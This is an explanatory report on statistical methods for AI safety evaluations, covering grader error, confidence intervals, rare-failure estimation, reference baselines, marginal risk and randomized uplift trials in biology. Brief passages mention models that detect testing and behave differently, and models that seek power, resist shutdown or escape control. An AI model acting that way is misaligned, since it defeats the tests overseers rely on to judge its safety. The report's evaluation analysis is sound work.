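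None of these intervals allows for mistakes in grading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a grading model's raw scores. In the earlier example, a grading model passed 70 percent of 1,000 answers, and a human check of 100 answers lowered the figure to 62 percent. The raw grades give an interval of 67 to 73 percent, which does not include the corrected figure. If the grading model wrongly passed 10 of the 100 answers and wrongly failed 2, the corrected interval is about 55 to 69 percent. Most of that width comes from the small number of human grades, so grading another 1,000 answers automatically would hardly narrow it.

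### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 70 percent on the 200 questions and model B gets 65 percent. The simplest comparison combines their standard errors, 3.2 and 3.4 points, into a standard error for the difference: √(3.2² + 3.4²) = 4.7 points. But both models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A *paired* comparison looks at the difference on each question, which removes much of the variation that comes from having an easy or difficult set. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions, then

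SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls from 4.7 to 3.0 points without any further testing. The gap is still not statistically significant, because its 95 percent interval, about −1 to 11 points, includes zero.

With these figures, both models are right on the same 117 or so questions and both are wrong on another 47. A alone is right on 23, and B alone on 13. Only those 36 questions help to show which model is better, and a fair coin tossed 36 times gives a split at least as uneven as 23 to 13 about 13 percent of the time.

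A gap that is not significant can still be real. A Bayesian analysis of the same results, starting with no preference between the models, would give A about a 95 percent chance of being better. If A were the new model and B the old one, a developer could correctly report "no significant increase" in a dangerous capability, even though the results would be compatible with an increase of 10 points. Whoever makes the release decision has to judge which end of the interval the company should act on.

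Evaluators can avoid some of these ambiguous results by calculating in advance how many questions they need. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 5-point gap between these models, they would need about 550 questions with a paired comparison, and about 1,400 if they compared only the overall scores. In a similar calculation for a 3-point gap, Miller gets 969 and suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. But Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. With the assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and the answer is about 730. Miller also assumes that evaluators know the exact probability that each model will answer each question correctly. If they have only one right or wrong answer per question, the formula gives about 3,600.

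### Comparing many models

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer checks 20 separate categories of harmful request after an update that changed nothing, the chance that at least one category shows a "significant" change at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The developer could then announce an improvement or investigate a problem when nothing has changed.

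Leaderboards have the same difficulty. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, so Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for significance. Each comparison has a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were really equal. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35 and so on, and once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, were not significant. The 0.8-point gap was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o.

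All three gaps narrowly missed the threshold, with corrected p-values of 0.065, and each would have been significant as the only comparison. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so the comparison could not be paired. Question-by-question results might show that all eight gaps are significant, so three is an upper limit on the number that are not. It is also unclear whether every model took the test under the same conditions, and correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix that. The models date from 2024, so the ranking no longer matters much, but a lead of about a point is weak evidence that one model is better than another, even on a benchmark of this size.

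*Don't Pass@k* recommends a simpler rule, which is to declare one model better only when the two intervals do not overlap. This prevents many false alarms but misses real differences. When the two scores are equally precise, the rule requires a gap about 40 percent larger than a direct test of the difference would, and the excess is even larger relative to a paired test.

### When a test finds no failures

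Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests. Its failure rate might be zero, or failures might be too rare to have appeared yet. To find an upper limit, evaluators can ask how high the failure rate p could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.003, or 0.3 percent

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 trials give a limit of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would lead to 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact two-sided interval, which splits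 the 5 percent chance of error between its two ends and gives a slightly higher limit of 0.37 percent.

This result can be much weaker if the requests are related. If the 1,000 requests are 100 versions each of 10 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test has only 10 independent trials and the upper limit is 26 percent. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures, from 0.3 to about 0.37 percent for 1,000 independent trials if the grader catches only 80 percent of them.

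Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a result without failures should count in a model's favour. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is almost no evidence. A modest benchmark can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare catastrophic ones.

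Running more prompts helps only to a limited extent. Even after 100,000 prompts without a failure, the evidence cannot favour the lower rate by two to one if the rates in question are below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should instead look for attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in the 0.1 percent example. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or unsafe, does little to distinguish them.

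### Estimating failures too rare to see

Most safety tests ask for one answer to each prompt, so they can miss prompts that produce a harmful answer only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that repeating a prompt exposed failures even at the setting that should remove randomness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked each one 10,000 times.

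Collecting 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They take answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

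The method requires access to the inside of the model, and its estimate will usually be too low if the altered version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even an exact estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the result for another.

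Nazeri and colleagues seek a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully, rather than an estimate of it. Their method searches for harmful answers to the prompt and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the classifier has labelled those answers correctly, the true probability is at least that total. The method can prove that a model is unsafe to some degree but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed some harmful answers.

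In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave across many more prompts than anyone has tested. They first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. The largest probabilities matter most, because a model may face a million prompts and fail on only the worst few.

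Jones and colleagues use a pattern in how the largest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, which means chances of about 0.6 percent and 2 percent. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then extend it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect the pattern, because the largest values from many distributions behave alike.

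One test of the forecasts used prompts that asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, the figure was 72 percent, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

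A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin is much better than assuming that failures will never happen because a test found none. The method's main weakness is that it assumes future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption is least likely to hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points and have no uncertainty estimates. The researchers could check them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extending the line twice as far as that on a logarithmic scale, with no data to confirm that it stays straight.

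### What the error bar leaves out

An error bar covers sampling uncertainty but not doubt about the method. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that is based on accuracy on mathematics problems. The error bar applies only to the accuracy, not to the claim about reasoning.

Poor elicitation usually lowers a score, whereas sampling error is about as likely to raise it as to lower it. If evaluators make little effort to elicit a model's best performance, and it scores 30 percent on a test of dangerous knowledge with an interval of 27 to 33 percent, its real ability is much more likely to be above that interval than below it.

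The most serious case is a model that can detect when it is being tested. Kaur points out that if the model first detects the test and then behaves the same way throughout, all its answers depend on that one decision. In terms of the design effect, every prompt belongs to the same group and the correlation is 1. A thousand refusals then count as one observation, and the 0.3 percent limit no longer applies.

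## What a result should be compared with

When a model scores 45 percent on a virology test, the error bar shows how precisely evaluators know the score, but not whether it is high. They need a reference point to judge that, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends considering comparisons with people or other models.

Evaluators can compare a result with an earlier or similar system, human experts, human novices, the tools people already have, or a stated risk tolerance, and they learn something different from each comparison.

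### Earlier systems and reference systems

A comparison with the previous model shows whether an update made things better or worse. It takes little extra work because the developer already has both models. The Network advises evaluators to grade both models' answers in the same way. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since the new model may perform below its best with a prompt that suits the old one.

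Comparing a new model only with the old one can mislead, because the old model may also have been bad. A developer that cuts harmful answers from 40 to 20 percent can truthfully report halving them, even though the new model still answers one request in five harmfully.

An outside reference system makes the comparison less dependent on one developer's history. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses one in AILuminate, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. The official test has 12,000 unpublished prompts per language. In mid-2026 the safety benchmark was still at version 1.0, with these grades:

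| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 percent or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade is an absolute standard. MLCommons sets the others relative to a reference rate, which is the worse of two models' rates. The two models are the best-scoring ones that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of the model's size).

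A system's grade can therefore change when the system does not. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 2 percent of its responses every year:

| Reference rate | Chatbot's rate divided by reference rate | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 2% | 1 | Good |
| 1% | 2 | Fair |
| 0.5% | 4 | Poor |

If the prompts stay the same, adding new small models to the comparison can lower the reference rate but never raise it, so a system's old grade tends to be higher than the one it would get now. As models improve and the reference rate drops below 0.2 percent, every system that qualifies for Very Good also qualifies for Excellent.

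The published grades show how much depends on the choice of reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, mostly from 2024, and grades none Excellent, four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. One of the Very Good systems is Gemma 2 9b, which is small and open enough to help set the reference. Its grade means it broke the rules at most half as often as the reference. If MLCommons had used the better of the two small models instead of the worse, the reference rate would have been at most half as high, and any system that only matched the actual reference would have been graded Fair or Poor instead of Good.

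Comparing two systems on the same test removes only some of the effect of grading errors. If 3 percent of a chatbot's responses and 1 percent of the reference's are unacceptable, and the grading model also wrongly flags 1 percent of each system's acceptable responses, the measured rates will be about 4 and 2 percent. The ratio falls from 3 to about 2, so a chatbot on the edge of Poor is rated well within Fair.

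According to MLCommons, a good grade means that a system is about as safe as the reference models, or safer, when tested on single prompts from users with little or moderate knowledge. MLCommons warns that it does not mean the system is free of risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good grades in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. MLCommons measures resistance to jailbreaks separately in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers 11 of the 12 categories.

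### Ratios and differences

A fivefold rise in harmful answers could be a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, which is 40 more harmful answers per 10,000 requests, or from 20 to 100 percent, which is 8,000 more. Ranking by ratio can also place a chatbot below one that breaks the rules four times as often. Under AILuminate's grading scheme, a chatbot that breaks the rules in 0.5 percent of its answers is Poor if the reference rate is 0.1 percent, while one that breaks them in 2 percent is Very Good if the reference rate is 4 percent.

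*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, and compares a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Worldwide, the first would mean hundreds of thousands more deaths a year, while the second would probably mean fewer than one.

Ratios are useful even when nobody knows the absolute level of risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are too rare to estimate their probability well, but that evaluators can still make meaningful comparisons. An experiment might show that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure, even if estimates of how many people would attempt an attack differ a hundredfold. Whether the doubling matters depends on those estimates, so a report should give both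 the ratio and the best available range for the starting level of risk.

A ratio is unstable when the baseline is small. If the old model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the new one fails on 5, the failure rate has risen fivefold, but that figure rests on only six failures. If the two models were equally likely to fail, six failures would still split at least this unevenly about 22 percent of the time, just as six tosses of a fair coin would.

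The same problem affects scores that divide a model's achievement by a human's. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) describes a task from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up software, on which the human expert's version ran only 1.001 times as fast as the original. On a logarithmic scale where matching the expert earns 1 point, a model that doubled the program's speed would earn about 693. Without a limit, that one task would account for a third of the benchmark score. The paper proposes capping each task at 3 points and replacing the expert's result if models often hit the cap.

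### Human experts and novices

Comparing a model with experts helps show whether it could do the work of a specialist whom an attacker, or a hospital, would otherwise need. Some measures build this comparison in. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and developers of self-driving cars compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

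A model that outscores experts on a test is not necessarily an expert, since a multiple-choice score may be weak evidence of practical skill. The experts' score can also be misleadingly low, because a specialist in influenza may do badly on questions about herpesviruses.

A model can also be compared with novices. If untrained people score 20 percent and the model scores 45, the model can answer questions that they cannot, and they might be able to learn from it. But the 25-point gap does not measure how much a novice would gain by using the model, because someone who does not know what to ask, or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, may gain almost nothing. Developers also have a reason to choose novices, who are easy to beat, when they want an impressive result, and experts when they want a reassuring one.

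### What makes a human score trustworthy

Many benchmark reports contain no human baseline (a score from people on the same test), and those that do often omit the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) examines reports on 101 benchmarks, mostly of how well models answer questions about images. Only 49 include a human baseline, and 47 of those give a number. Just one states how long people had, and just one the screen resolution. The proportions may differ for tests of dangerous abilities, but a missing time limit makes any human score hard to interpret. Experts might score 25 percent with two minutes per question and 60 percent with an hour and a library.

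*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers with a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important differences from the model's test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

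People's scores also depend on pay and instructions. A flat fee per question rewards quick guessing, whereas a bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to try. If evaluators have spent a week improving the model's prompt on sample questions, people who see the format for the first time are at a disadvantage, which a few practice questions would reduce.

Whether a model and a human expert should be tested under identical conditions depends on the question. Evaluators should deny both the internet if they want to find out whether the model knows more virology than virologists do, but they should let the virologists use whatever they normally use if they want to find out whether the model could replace one.

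The human score also needs an error bar, and its width usually depends on the number of people tested. Suppose eight virologists each answer the 200-question test and average 38 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points between them. The standard error is 12/√8, or 4.2 points. With so few people, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 28 to 48 percent. The model's 45 percent lies inside this interval, so the evaluators cannot claim that the model outperforms virologists in general. Doubling the number of questions would barely help, because answers from the same person are correlated, as are answers to questions about the same passage. Recruiting 80 virologists would narrow the interval to about 3 points on either side, but would cost ten times as much.

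Evaluators also have to use the same kind of score for the model and for the people it is compared with. A model's best score from ten attempts will look good beside the average person's single attempt. *STREAM* asks for a justification if the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of figure as the model's. An average can also mislead, since a group planning an attack needs only one very good virologist.

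### Existing tools and marginal risk

People who want dangerous information already have textbooks, search engines and other AI models. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond some baseline, which is often what people could do without the model. Engineers in nuclear energy and transport used the idea first. European transport regulators, for instance, apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

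The term "marginal risk" became common in AI in 2024, during an argument about whether developers should release models that anyone can download and alter. Several warnings about such models showed that they could do something harmful, but not whether other tools could do it too. To estimate the marginal risk, an analyst has to identify a specific threat and work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then assesses what the model changes and how easily defenders could respond. Email filters that catch scams written by people may also catch scams written by a model. But making fake sexual pictures of a particular person takes much less skill with a downloadable image model than with photo-editing software, and users can remove any safeguards from the model.

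The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which a control group has only the internet. These comparisons are still uncommon for downloadable models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that most evaluations do not systematically compare these models with existing tools.

AI developers consider marginal risk when choosing which dangers to plan for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". This keeps attention on risks a company can change, since withholding a model that only repeats information found in any library doesn't protect anyone.

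Comparing AI risk with the risk that existed without AI can mislead when analysts assume that people can use any information that is public. A protocol may have been online for years without helping anyone who lacked the training to follow it, and an AI model that patiently tutored them could change that. Some risks also have no earlier baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical rates and case studies, but notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, which have no such baseline.

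### How small increases add up

The main objection to marginal risk arises because "existing tools" now include powerful AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two comparisons that developers often conflate. A *pre-AI* baseline assumes a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

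Suppose that attackers without AI would cause one outbreak a century, and that companies approve any model that raises the risk by no more than 10 percent over the previous model. If each of 24 releases raises the risk by the full 10 percent, all of them pass, but the risk grows to 1.1²⁴, or almost ten times, its original level, about one outbreak a decade. The last release alone adds nearly as much risk as existed at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines could keep anyone from noticing it.

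The baseline can also be a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this comparison in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI reserved a similar right only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

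One argument for comparing a model's risk with that of models already available is that strict safeguards may cost a lot and prevent little if an equally capable model with no safeguards is free to download. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The argument mostly fails for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice reaches people who never used the first. And if each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent. Companies would also have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when they struggle to assess their own.

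Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that once two models can each enable the same attack, neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition. They compare the general problem to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without working in that mine.

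Both baselines are needed. The post-AI comparison helps a company decide whether withholding one model would make a difference, while the pre-AI comparison shows governments and the public how much risk the industry as a whole has created. A developer that reports only the post-AI figure omits this industry-wide risk.

### Stated tolerances

A tolerance is a level of risk that an organisation has decided to accept. It is the only reference point that directly shows whether a risk is acceptable, and NIST expects organisations to document theirs. A tolerance is useful only if it is clear and evaluators can express their results in the same units. For example, if a company will accept one additional outbreak in a thousand years, evaluators cannot tell from a score of 45 percent on a virology test whether the company has stayed within that limit.

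Most AI developers avoid this difficulty by setting capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve developers it assesses below 25 percent for defining tolerances that outsiders could verify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) surveys thresholds for cyberattacks and finds many undefined words, such as "meaningful" and "material", and few clear baselines. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which specifies the severity but not the probability that a tolerance also needs.

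Only one threshold among the frameworks in the survey, published in January 2026, was expressed as a multiple. Magic, an AI coding company, set its limit at a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold for finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework used a twofold increase in productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Magic's wording implies a comparison with the same attacker working without the model, but leaves unclear whether that attacker may use other AI models.

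If a threshold doesn't specify a baseline, the choice of baseline could decide whether a model crosses it. Suppose an attack costs an expert $1 million without AI, $150,000 with the best model already on the market and $90,000 with a new one. The new model cuts the cost by a factor of 11 compared with using no AI, which crosses the threshold, but only by a factor of 1.7 compared with using the existing model, which falls well short.

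## Controlled experiments on what AI adds to human ability

Researchers can measure what a model adds to the tools people already have by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how well they do. They call the difference *uplift*. Testing the model alone cannot measure it. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice with o3 could do anything in a laboratory that a novice with a search engine could not.

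### How an uplift trial works

Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't can't show what the AI contributed, because the users may be keener or better with computers. *Random assignment* solves this problem by letting chance decide who uses AI, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Some differences will remain by chance, and the confidence interval allows for those.

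The *control group* should have whatever people would use without the model, which usually means the internet. Providing internet access without AI has become harder because search engines now show AI answers above their results. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10 to 30 percent, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group will then succeed 15 percent of the time, and the measured gap will be 15 points instead of 20.

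*Blinding* means hiding who is in which group. Researchers can't hide this from participants because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and participants who know they have one may try harder. But researchers can hide it from the graders.

Researchers *preregister* a trial by publicly recording, before it starts, what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they cannot pick out a lucky result afterwards. They also name a *primary outcome*, the result they will judge the trial by. Any other results are weaker evidence.

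Finally, researchers decide how many people to recruit. A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Power depends on the number of participants and on how often the control group succeeds, which researchers have to guess in advance.

### The Active Site trial

Early laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such experiments are hard to do well and can take months. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial so far.

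*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

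The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off, so the trial measured the hazard. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group. Four of its 76 members later reported occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

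Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial and registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They replaced their planned statistical test because too few participants had succeeded for it to work properly. After the sessions ended, they also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did not know which group would gain from the lower target when they set it. If they had known, the change could have biased the trial.

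Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The *risk ratio*, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures in their original groups. Removing them could have made the groups less alike, because people who give up on a task with AI may differ from people who give up without it.

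The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 62 percent without, a difference that is significant by the usual standard. But that comparison leaves out the dropouts, and the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

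Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

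### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The confidence interval for the risk ratio is wide because only nine people finished the core tasks. It ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of a significant result. Outside experts and forecasters also expected far more successes than the trial produced. Only 6.6 percent of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling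 of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The trial did rule out a gain as large as the 22 percentage points in the original plan. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, and a 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. A gain of up to 7 points is still possible, and it could matter if many people tried.

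Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and tasks' difficulty, and uses the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and gives a probability of about 86 percent that AI helps at all.

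This analysis is probably the best single summary of the trial, and it points to a modest benefit. However, the researchers chose it after seeing how few people succeeded, and the upper limit of 2.62 applies to one task in a well-equipped laboratory. An attacker would need to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and complete every stage in order, none of which the trial tested.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

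There are two main explanations for why AI did not help more. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If a lack of this knowledge was the obstacle, improving the written advice would make little difference. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which newer models might correct.

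Some of the participants' behaviour supports the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

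*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence for the second explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, which begins with a step that needs no manual skill. In that step, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them.

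The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, or 21 percent, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed what they actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
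| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the hands-on step, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have made mistakes in the laboratory. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest. Random assignment doesn't protect against this, because it made the two original groups alike but didn't make the people who chose well within a group like those who chose badly.

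The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's main result, and the 41 percent success rate applies to only one step and doesn't measure uplift. But the reanalysis makes bad advice look like a much larger part of the problem. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is generous for the same reason that the 41 percent figure is.

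Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. This is plausible, though a correct answer helps only if the novice recognises it and can carry it out.

### When the task is on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work that people can do entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several AI models, while others had only the internet.

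Novices with AI had an accuracy of just over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the control group, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in the success rate. The novices with AI scored higher than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the advantage, because the control group no longer had to find the paper.

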